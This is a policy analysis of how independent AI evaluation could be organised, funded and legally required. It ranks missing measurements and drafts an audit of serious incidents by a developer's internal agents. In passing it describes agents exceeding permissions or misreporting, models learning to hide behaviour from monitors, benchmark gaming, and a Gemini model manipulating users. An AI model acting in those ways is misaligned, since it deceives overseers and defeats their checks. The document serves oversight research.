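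The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on which claims an audit should be able to support. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, leads the institute, which launched in January 2026. AVERI's founding framework defines four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). With common levels, a reader could distinguish a four-day test of a public product from months of work with internal records, even if the conclusion in both reports was that a risk was low.

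Shared bodies could also keep test questions secret from developers, who might otherwise train on them. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, runs AILuminate privately and holds sets of prompts in reserve so it can rotate them. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute, so secrecy need not slow testing much.

These bodies have ties of their own. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI. Evaluators have a commercial or professional interest in standards that their own organisations already meet, so universities and public bodies should help write them. The standards are also voluntary, so a developer can still hire an evaluator that ignores them.

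### Which organisation for which measurement

Non-profit evaluators are the best choice for testing how long AI agents can work on their own, because comparisons over several years need a consistent method and a tester with no product to sell. Commercial firms could recruit and time the people who provide the human baselines. Universities have an advantage in testing research judgment, because they can more easily find expert raters from different fields and hide from them who wrote each answer.

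Measuring the speed of AI development and the rate of misbehaviour inside a company requires private records, which developers have to supply. An embedded non-profit should choose the sample and check the results. A university or a non-profit could use public models to run the first experiments on how misbehaviour spreads between agents. Only developers can repeat those experiments with thousands of unreleased agents, preferably with an assessor observing.

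Universities should lead long studies of beliefs, dependence and distress. Participants can use ordinary chatbots, so the researchers don't need a developer's permission, and a university is more likely than a small evaluator to keep a panel going for years. Biology trials, however, require unfiltered models and may produce dangerous information. A specialist non-profit such as Active Site could run them with a government institute, which can bring in security experts and handle results that are too dangerous to publish.

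Monthly tests of live safeguards suit commercial evaluators, since the work is repetitive and a large firm can cover many languages. Someone other than the tested company should choose the firm and control its payment. Compliance reviews suit an accounting firm working with an AI evaluator, a pairing Homewood and colleagues suggest. If a developer refuses them access, a funder can do little except publicise the refusal. In the EU, however, the AI Office could demand the documents and test the model itself.

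## Who could pay, and what law could require

All of these organisations need money, and those that test unreleased models also need access that only developers can give, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Whoever supplies the money or access gains some influence over what gets measured.

### Philanthropy

Donations pay for much of the independent testing of advanced models. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months, while its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies. One is the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large proposals. It raised about $38 million for Canary,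 a project with METR and RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

Donors choose the subject and usually leave the method to evaluators. Even a small grant can fill a specific gap. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a $500,000 grant to a team at FAR.AI for new manipulation tests for the EU AI Office. The team had previously found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when made directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

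Donor funding biases safety testing towards the risks donors worry about. Many evaluators grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose AI donors have mostly worried about catastrophe and human extinction. This may be one reason tests of AI systems' hacking and biology capabilities are more advanced than studies of their effect on loneliness.

Some donors also invest in AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how billionaires invest in these companies and fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator $5 million. If a harsh report lowers the share price by 1%, the donor loses $10 million, twice the amount of the gift.

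Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that the public will judge the whole structure rather than individual intentions. This is a fair point about trust, but the article gives no example of an evaluator softening a finding to please a donor. A foundation could partly address the problem cheaply by publishing its own and its main donors' holdings in AI companies next to each grant.

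### Venture capital

Vals AI raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led the round, calls the company "AI's independent scorekeeper" in *investing in vals*. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that the company's revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and that its customer base has doubled.

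When investors fund testing, customers decide what gets measured, because investors expect a return. A law firm that wants to know which model handles contracts best has a good reason to buy a test. No customer has the same reason to buy a three-year study of whether chatbots make people lonelier, because people who didn't pay would benefit from the results too.

Evaluators with investors may want to sell to the companies they test. Gray Swan, which measured how often models cheat, raised $40 million. According to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*, it appears as a security evaluator in 11 recent system cards and plans to use some of the money to strengthen its relationships with AI developers. Its results can still be right, but anyone relying on them should ask what share of its revenue comes from the developers it ranks.

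### When the tested company pays

When a developer pays for an evaluation, it can choose the evaluator, narrow the question and decide whether to hire the same people again. The standard warning is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting its client.

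An evaluator's other business with a developer often matters more than the audit fee. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year, and the evaluator's parent company earns another $50 million from other business with the developer. If a harsh report adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing all of that income, its expected cost is $5.2 million, compared with $200,000 if only the audit fee were at stake.

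The risk of losing its reputation is not always enough to make an auditor report fraud, even if that reputation is worth more than any client. Andersen did not report the fraud at Enron, and it lost its whole business over the scandal. In 2002 the US Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

Evaluators have proposed a similar rule for themselves. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum in September 2026, says that no developer should own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that payment must not depend on the findings. These conditions would allow a fixed fee, but apparently not Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, an Accenture business, because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products.

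Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also wants pooled funding. She compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

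### Free access and later jobs

METR refuses fees, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses free model access and usage from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Developers therefore influence which models METR can test and when. METR can avoid this by testing models after release without the developer's involvement, as it did with DeepSeek-R1.

A donor could fairly easily replace free usage by paying the ordinary price. METR used about $400,000 worth, less than 1% of $71 million, in its analysis of the Hugging Face attack. But access to an unreleased model isn't for sale. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators feel they must watch what they say about a company if they hope to be invited again.

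No disclosure form can remove that worry, but a form could close some gaps in AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard. AEF-1 asks whether staff currently work for the tested company or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman points out that this question misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. His example, which links to METR's own disclosures, is an evaluator on METR's study of AI research at Anthropic who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR could still correctly answer "No". By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

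Goodfire, for example, has ties to two competing AI companies. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and it is now an assessor at OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

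Evaluators should copy the journals' four-year rule. It requires disclosure rather than exclusion, so it wouldn't shrink an already small pool of experts.

### Government money

Governments can pay for measurements that have no customer. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the UK institute as a place where researchers can study AI without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. But ministers and officials set the priorities, so the work tends to favour national security and whatever the current government cares about. Public funding also doesn't guarantee access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

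Political control is a further concern in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral technical overseers. It proposes that an agency accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, rather than do the testing itself.

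In Europe, donors are partly filling in for the state. Founders Pledge says the EU AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety rules and that non-profits are helping. A donor who pays for a regulator's tests should expect the regulator to choose what to test and keep the right to reject the result. Otherwise private donors would be influencing enforcement.

Grant applicants can also try the UK institute's programmes for outside researchers and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Such funders usually set the subjects of their calls in advance, so applicants have to check whether the missing measurement fits a current call.

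### A pooled levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the largest developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million when they wrote. The fund, rather than the developers, would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors who work with only one developer would have to rotate after a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference.

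A levy on revenue would be another way to fill the pot. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year. At the costs estimated in earlier sections, that would easily cover:

- timing people on 50 month-long tasks, about $5 million;
- a biology trial with 860 people, about $10.7 million at Active Site's cost per participant;
- compliance reviews of 12 developers, about $2.8 million;
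- a year of blind-scored tests of research judgment, about $0.2 million.

Together these come to less than $19 million. The estimates leave out some costs, such as writing the long tasks, but even double that total would be less than 40% of the levy.

A levy on capital spending could largely miss a developer that rents its chips, because it has little capital spending of its own. Revenue is easier to check, but a company like Google earns most of its revenue from other products, so the rules would have to define which part counts as AI. A levy on revenue would also miss a young company that trains a dangerous model before it has any revenue.

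Whether companies can leave the fund matters even more. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an opt-in fee, which needs less political support than a tax. But if five companies each pay $20 million and one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, which might influence its board's next choice of assessor. This pressure is much weaker than the pressure on an evaluator with one paying client, but only a compulsory levy would remove it.

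The fund's board would decide what to measure. A board dominated by developers may favour assessors who cause little trouble, while a board of AI safety specialists might neglect everyday harms. Koivula and Tlaie's mixed advice and the federation's neutral assignment of auditors both help with these problems. Neither stops an assessor from hoping for a job at the company or a developer from refusing access.

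Insurers might eventually pay indirectly. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers offer lower premiums to companies that pass credible assessments. If a developer paid $20 million a year in premiums, a 5% discount would save it $1 million, more than the cost of four compliance reviews. However, insurers find it hard to price a risk that could cause losses everywhere at once, and companies have little reason to insure against harm for which they aren't legally liable. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also call for stronger liability laws.

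### Whether money or staff is the bottleneck

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." He thinks the field needs a viable business model, and asks whether an auditor would still get business after an unfavourable report. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says her problem is a lack of qualified people. Business Standard reports that METR had about 35 employees when she said this and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

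They may both be right, because Venkatasubramanian is talking about a whole field and Barnes about its best-known non-profit. If a METR researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $71 million would pay for 142 years of one researcher's work, or almost three years for a staff of 50. Few other non-profits have that much money. Commonplace's *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter*, an interview with METR's president, raises computing power and organisational bottlenecks as other constraints.

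A funder could collect evidence that separates the two explanations:

- Ask evaluators how many funded jobs they have open, and for how long. Jobs that stay empty at high salaries suggest a shortage of staff.
- Ask how many qualified applicants they turned away because they couldn't pay them. A large number suggests a shortage of money.
- Ask foundations for good proposals they rejected only because their budget ran out, and check whether those teams already had the people.
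- Follow METR through 2027. If most of the new money is still unspent and the team has barely grown, Barnes's explanation looks better.

Where new staff come from also matters. If evaluators hire 50 people in a year and 35 of them already worked for other evaluators, the field has grown by only 15. Higher salaries might then mainly move the same experts between employers.

A shortage of money can also cause a shortage of staff later, because people are less likely to train for a job that depends on a two-year grant. A funder could test this by offering five-year posts or paid training places and seeing whether more qualified people apply than for short contracts at the same salary.

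Whether more money would help probably depends on the measurement. Finding out whether an unreleased model hides its abilities takes rare skills, and more money may not buy them quickly. But a biology trial mostly needs laboratory staff, a panel study of loneliness needs survey researchers, and compliance reviews need auditors. These professions are much larger than the field of AI evaluation, so money can probably get those measurements started within a year or two.

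### What current rules compel

Laws and voluntary agreements now mention outside evaluation quite often, but few of them make a developer produce a particular measurement.

| Rule | What it compels | From when | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | The developer can do the testing itself, and incident reports need no count of total use |
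| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation in certain cases, for developers that sign | July 2025 | A developer can decline to sign |
| California SB 813 | No particular measurement; sets standards for organisations that verify AI systems | Signed September 2026 | Apparently no duty to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | No particular measurement; creates a registry of AI auditors | Signed September 2026 | Being on a register doesn't give an auditor access |
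| Federal FRONTIER Act | Would require testing and provide for independent verification organisations | Introduced July 2026; still a bill | Nothing until Congress passes it |
| White House Accord | Nothing legally; signatories pledge to monitor their systems and work with an outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026 | No legal penalty for breaking the pledge |

NPR reports that the EU AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. Koivula and Tlaie write that the Code of Practice, which is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, requires independent assessments in some situations. The Code also excuses a signatory that looks early for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one. Barnes's shortage of staff could therefore give developers a legal exemption, and an adviser should ask the EU AI Office how often they have used it.

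The EU's duty to report incidents comes closest to supplying the missing count of misbehaviour in real use, but it gives only the number of serious incidents, without the runs or hours needed to calculate a rate. The Code also concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, so it does little to fill the gaps in measuring loneliness or lost skills.

California's two laws increase the supply of evaluators before creating much demand for them. State statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify another date. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend whether to require embedded evaluators at the developers of the most powerful systems, and whether to define an adequate AI audit. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the group was due to report in November 2026. If the state adopts both ideas, the two laws could matter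 much more.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California bills. This could mean the bills require little of them, but OpenAI also says it would prefer a federal requirement, which would spare it from following different rules in each state. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar verification schemes.

Illinois SB 315 also covers audits. NPR reported in late September 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluation. An adviser who wants to rely on SB 315 should therefore check its current text for when any audit duty begins, who chooses the auditor, and whether the audit covers models used internally.

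The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. In September another member of Congress, Ted Lieu, called for a committee vote on it. Fathom, the non-profit that promotes independent verification, helped draft the bill. In Fathom's scheme the government would license private organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight these organisations could become dependent on developers' money and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence reduces that risk only if the government is willing to withdraw it, and bond rating agencies show that official recognition alone isn't enough.

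OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". The one-page text leaves a lot of room for interpretation. According to NPR, the outside evaluator is supposed to assess a company's safety practices. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as living up to the accord, and thezvi finds this plausible. However, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

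### Writing a law that produces a measurement

A badly written legal duty can make testing worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the main risks and protect AI companies more than people. Bauer-Kahan worries instead about voluntary tests, which companies may run just to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

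The wording decides much of this. A company could satisfy a duty to obtain "an annual independent safety audit" by paying someone to read its policies. A more useful law would name the claim and the figures needed to judge it, for example:

"Every six months, the developer must report the numbers of serious incidents, runs and hours for internal and customer use, and the share of staged incidents that its monitors caught. An evaluator whom the developer did not choose must check a random sample."

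This would require a measurement that nobody has published. The law should let the evaluator choose the test questions, since developers could train their models on any benchmark named in the law. It should also let a regulator update the definition of an incident without a new statute.

Legislators can also provide access, which donors can't buy. A law could give accredited evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, and cover models that a company uses only internally. It could protect employees who speak to evaluators, and forbid a developer from shutting out an evaluator because of an unfavourable finding. Developers would reasonably want security requirements in return.

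Studies of people are harder to compel. The law can't make volunteers stay in a panel for three years, but it could require developers to give researchers a user's chat records if the user consents. A levy could fund the study.

Transformer points out that a company has no obligation to listen to the institutes that test its models before release. Giving evaluators a veto would allow tests that are often rushed and sometimes wrong to block a release. A more modest rule would require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing before release, and to send both the finding and the answer to the regulator.

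## Choosing which measurement to commission first

Funders can't pay for every missing measurement at once, nor can legislators compel them all. The UK AI Security Institute reports that INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation, advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to start by identifying which decision a result would inform. Doing so rules out some studies but doesn't rank the rest.

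### A rule for ranking

A simple score can do that:

score = chance that the result changes a decision × stakes per year × years the result stays valid / cost

This is a rough version of what decision theorists call the value of information. A result that wouldn't change any decision scores zero, however interesting it is.

Whoever commissions a measurement can estimate the chance that it will change a decision by listing the possible results and asking the decision-maker what they would do after each. The answers should be in writing, because people easily explain away results they dislike. Suppose a trial has a 40% chance of finding a large effect, and a company has a 50% chance of tightening its filters if it does. The chance of changing the decision is then 20%, before allowing for the risk that the trial never finishes. If the company will tighten its filters whatever the trial finds,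 the chance is zero.

The stakes of a decision are the harm from getting it wrong for a year. Few people can credibly estimate that harm in money, but ranking decisions only requires ratios. A funder can give one decision 100 points and ask several people how many points the others deserve. Their answers may differ tenfold, so it is worth keeping the whole range.

How long a result stays valid should be counted from the day it is available, not the day the study starts. Evidence that a model is dangerous usually stays valid longer than evidence that it is safe, because new models are rarely less capable than old ones. If novices can complete a laboratory sequence with a 2026 model, they can probably do it with an equally unfiltered 2027 model, but failure with the 2026 model would be weak evidence that they would fail with the next one.

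A funder should divide a measurement's value by the amount it requires of whichever resource is scarcest. For a funder with plenty of money but few qualified evaluators, that resource is evaluators' time, measured in months, rather than dollars.

The first step is usually to ask a developer for a figure that already exists, such as an unreleased model's time horizon or the counts from its monitors, because asking takes almost no effort.

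### The gaps in early December 2026

Every "never made" entry in this table is provisional. Most of the costs are rough calculations from published prices and assumed pay rates. The only guide to the cost of measuring the speed of AI development is METR's statement in November 2025 that each of its main lines of work, including risk assessment, could use about $5 million in 2026.

| Missing measurement | Grade | Main obstacle | Rough cost | Best placed |
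|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on varied month-long tasks | Never made | Money | Over $5 million for human baselines alone | Non-profit evaluator, with a commercial firm to time people |
| Research judgment, scored blind alongside human work | Never made | Method: raters disagree | $150,000 for the first round | University |
| Speed-up of AI development, comparable across companies | Never made outside Anthropic; there, most of the key evidence is made but not published | Access | Perhaps $5 million a year | Embedded non-profit |
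| Rate of serious incidents in real use, checked by outsiders | Never made; OpenAI's replayed tasks are made only by the developer | Access | $50,000 for reading, plus other work | Embedded non-profit |
| How far misbehaviour spreads between agents | Not yet graded; needs a full search | Method | $100,000 to $200,000 | University or non-profit |
| Laboratory success of novices with current models | Made once, on models now outdated; never made for 2026 models | Money | $1.9 million for 153 people | Specialist non-profit with a government institute |
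| Lasting effects on beliefs, dependence and distress | Not yet graded; needs a full search | Money, for several years | No estimate | University |
| Monthly tests of safeguards in live products | Made only by the developer | Access | No estimate | Commercial evaluator |
| Whether a developer follows its own safety rules | Never made | Access | $232,000 per developer, plus its staff and lawyers | Accounting firm with an AI evaluator |

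A funder without good relations with developers can start on most of the five measurements where access is not the main obstacle, although the biology trial still needs an unfiltered model. To argue for measuring the speed of AI development, funders can cite OpenAI's view that laboratories should be required to track and publish indicators of how far AI is accelerating AI development.

### Three candidates

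The candidates are a suite of 50 month-long tasks, a repeat of Active Site's biology trial with current models, and an audited rate of serious incidents in one developer's internal use. The numbers below are illustrative, and a funder should replace them with its own.

| | Month-long tasks | Biology trial | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a usable result | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| Chance that it calls for a different decision | 80% | 50% | 50% |
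| Chance that someone then acts on it | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Overall chance of changing a decision | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Stakes, in points per year | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Years valid | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost | $8 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Score per $1 million | 2.8 | 10 | 15 |

The suite would cost $3 million on top of the human baselines, for writing the tasks and running the models. How long it stays useful depends on how fast models improve. If a 40-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will complete about half of the suite's 170-hour tasks by the time it is ready, seven months from now. With a typical slope (β = 0.6), they will complete almost three-quarters nine months later, and the suite will be getting less useful for setting an upper limit.

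The trial gets the highest stakes rating because an engineered outbreak could kill a very large number of people. It would be the same size as the original, so it could detect only a large effect. An 860-person trial could detect a doubling, but would cost about $10.7 million. Even if the larger trial raised the overall chance to 30%, the score would fall to 2.8.

The incident rate scores well on action because the developer would agree beforehand how to respond to a bad result. But the rate won't stay valid for long, because internal use changes quickly. According to OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. A rate measured in one season may not apply to the next season's work, even if the model stays the same.

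### What would change the order

The incident rate ranks first only if a developer cooperates. If the chance of a usable result is 30% instead of 75%, its score falls to 6 and the biology trial ranks first. A funder can check this at little cost by approaching several developers and giving them three months to agree to terms. If none does, the funder can pay for the biology trial instead.

The ranking also depends on the stakes. The trial ranks above the incident rate if its stakes are more than 300 points, so someone who thinks a year of wrong decisions about biology is four times as bad as a year of wrong decisions about internal agents should start with the trial.

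The suite is harder to move up the ranking. If it stayed useful for three years, its score would be about 11, enough for second place. But Naam argues that automatically scored tests overstate what agents can do in real work, which is a reason to lower the suite's estimated chance of changing a decision unless people grade some of the tasks.

The scores before dividing by cost are in the reverse order, with 22.5 points for the suite, 20 for the trial and 15 for the incident rate. A funder who can afford all three should therefore not treat the suite as the least valuable. If the scarce resource is instead AI evaluators' time, and the suite needs 24 months of it, the trial four and the incident audit 12, then the trial ranks first. It scores 5 points per month, against 1.25 for the audit and 0.9 for the suite, because laboratory staff do most of the trial's work.

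### A draft commission for the incident rate

On the original numbers, the funder should commission the incident rate. The agreement could read:

1. *Question.* From 1 February to 30 April 2027, how often did the developer's internal agents cause a serious incident, per run and per hour? An incident is serious if an agent knowingly exceeds its permission, or hides or misreports something important, in a way that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Attempts that a safeguard blocked count. Training and test runs that can reach outside systems get a separate rate.
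2. *Decision.* If the upper limit on the rate in ordinary work is above one in 500 runs, the developer will require human approval whenever an agent uses a password or an outside network, until a repeat audit finds a lower rate.
3. *Access.* Assessors can read complete runs, including the models' raw reasoning, on the developer's machines. They can see the monitors' records and the agents' permissions, and can interview any employee in private. The funder chooses and pays the assessors. They hold no shares in the developer and disclose any job talks with it.
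4. *Analysis.* The assessors publish their plan before they see any runs. They draw 20 runs at random from each of 3,000 employees and plant 200 staged incidents. Two assessors separately grade every flagged run and a sample of the others, without seeing the developer's verdicts. They calculate a 95% upper limit that allows for missed incidents and for similarities between one person's runs.
5. *Publication.* The assessors publish their report by 30 June 2027, whatever they find. The developer sees a draft one week earlier and can point out errors, but it can't block or delay the report. It can redact personal details, trade secrets and working attack methods, but not the numbers of incidents, runs and hours, the detection rate or the upper limit. The report describes each redaction and whether a conclusion depends on it. If the developer withdraws, the assessors announce it.
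6. *Expiry.* The result expires on 31 December 2027, or earlier if a new model takes over most of the agents' internal work. After that, the developer may not cite it as evidence about its current agents.

The sample includes only 20 runs per person because one person's runs resemble each other. With the correlation assumed earlier, these 60,000 runs count as about 20,700 independent ones. Reviewing five times as many runs from the same people would increase the equivalent number of independent runs by only about a third.

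A model could plausibly pass or fail the threshold of one in 500. Suppose the monitors catch 60% of incidents. If the true rate were one in 1,600, the rate at which OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra in replayed tasks, the upper limit would typically be about one in 860, and the developer would pass. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of one in 740, the limit would be about one in 490, and the developer would narrowly fail. Chance could change the second result, so a developer near the threshold should expect a larger repeat measurement.

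Sampling the same number of runs from every employee would under-represent heavy users. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile uses almost ten times as much as the median researcher. The analysis therefore has to give heavy users' runs more weight, which makes the estimate less precise. A small pilot would show how much precision is lost and whether a larger sample is needed.

Several of the terms have precedents. METR gave companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* one week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. But that project let companies leave silently, which the fifth clause forbids. The audit also covers a period of the company's work rather than the release of one model, which METR considers a much more promising approach for risks from misaligned AI.

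A developer will want its secrets protected in return. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The funder could require any assessor to provide the same protections.

EU law may eventually provide more access than this agreement does. Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft rules that would entitle evaluators working under the AI Act to access the model's weights and the computers that run it, and to have every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. An adviser should check whether the final rules kept this wording.

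### The case against measuring more

Once a test is public, developers can train on it or on tasks like it. In late 2025, *How to game the METR plot* argued that a developer could lengthen its model's time horizon by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's suite then had only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes would have raised the result noticeably. Tests of behaviour have the same problem. Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

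Evaluators can keep their test questions private, but a developer can still train on similar ones without seeing the originals. Private questions also need good security. Attackers tried an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed in its systems, and METR (2026) treated this as a near miss. Outsiders also can't check a private test for bad questions.

An incident audit has no test questions to leak, but a developer could train its models until the monitors stop flagging them. The models might then behave better, or they might only have learned to hide what they do. Staged incidents wouldn't show which had happened, because people write them, not the trained models.

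Some results would help people who want to cause harm. A detailed report on the biology trial, for example, could show them which steps beginners fail at and which model gives the best advice. Evaluators can disclose in stages, publishing the overall result first and giving the dangerous details only to the developer and a government institute. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. It makes an exception for material such as weapons-related datasets and ways around a model's safeguards.

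Staged disclosure has two weaknesses. The headline result alone can be dangerous, since a finding that AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed might encourage someone to try. The withheld details may also be the ones other scientists need to find a mistake. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, partly because this makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. For the biology trial, a second team with security clearance could check the withheld details, though the public would have to trust both teams.

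The objection that a passed test creates false confidence is the hardest to answer. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that auditors of large systems find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Evaluators can state the limits of their results, but a company can leave them out of its press release. Requiring a number and an expiry date in the commission helps a little, because "fewer than one serious incident in 860 runs, until December" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than "passed".

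A funder can include this risk in the ranking by subtracting the chance that a result makes a decision worse from the chance that it improves one. If the incident audit has a 30% chance of improving a decision and a 5% chance of giving false reassurance that does as much harm as an improvement does good, its score falls from 15 to 12.5, still ahead of the trial's 10. If the chance of false reassurance is above 10%, the trial comes first, unless it carries a similar risk.
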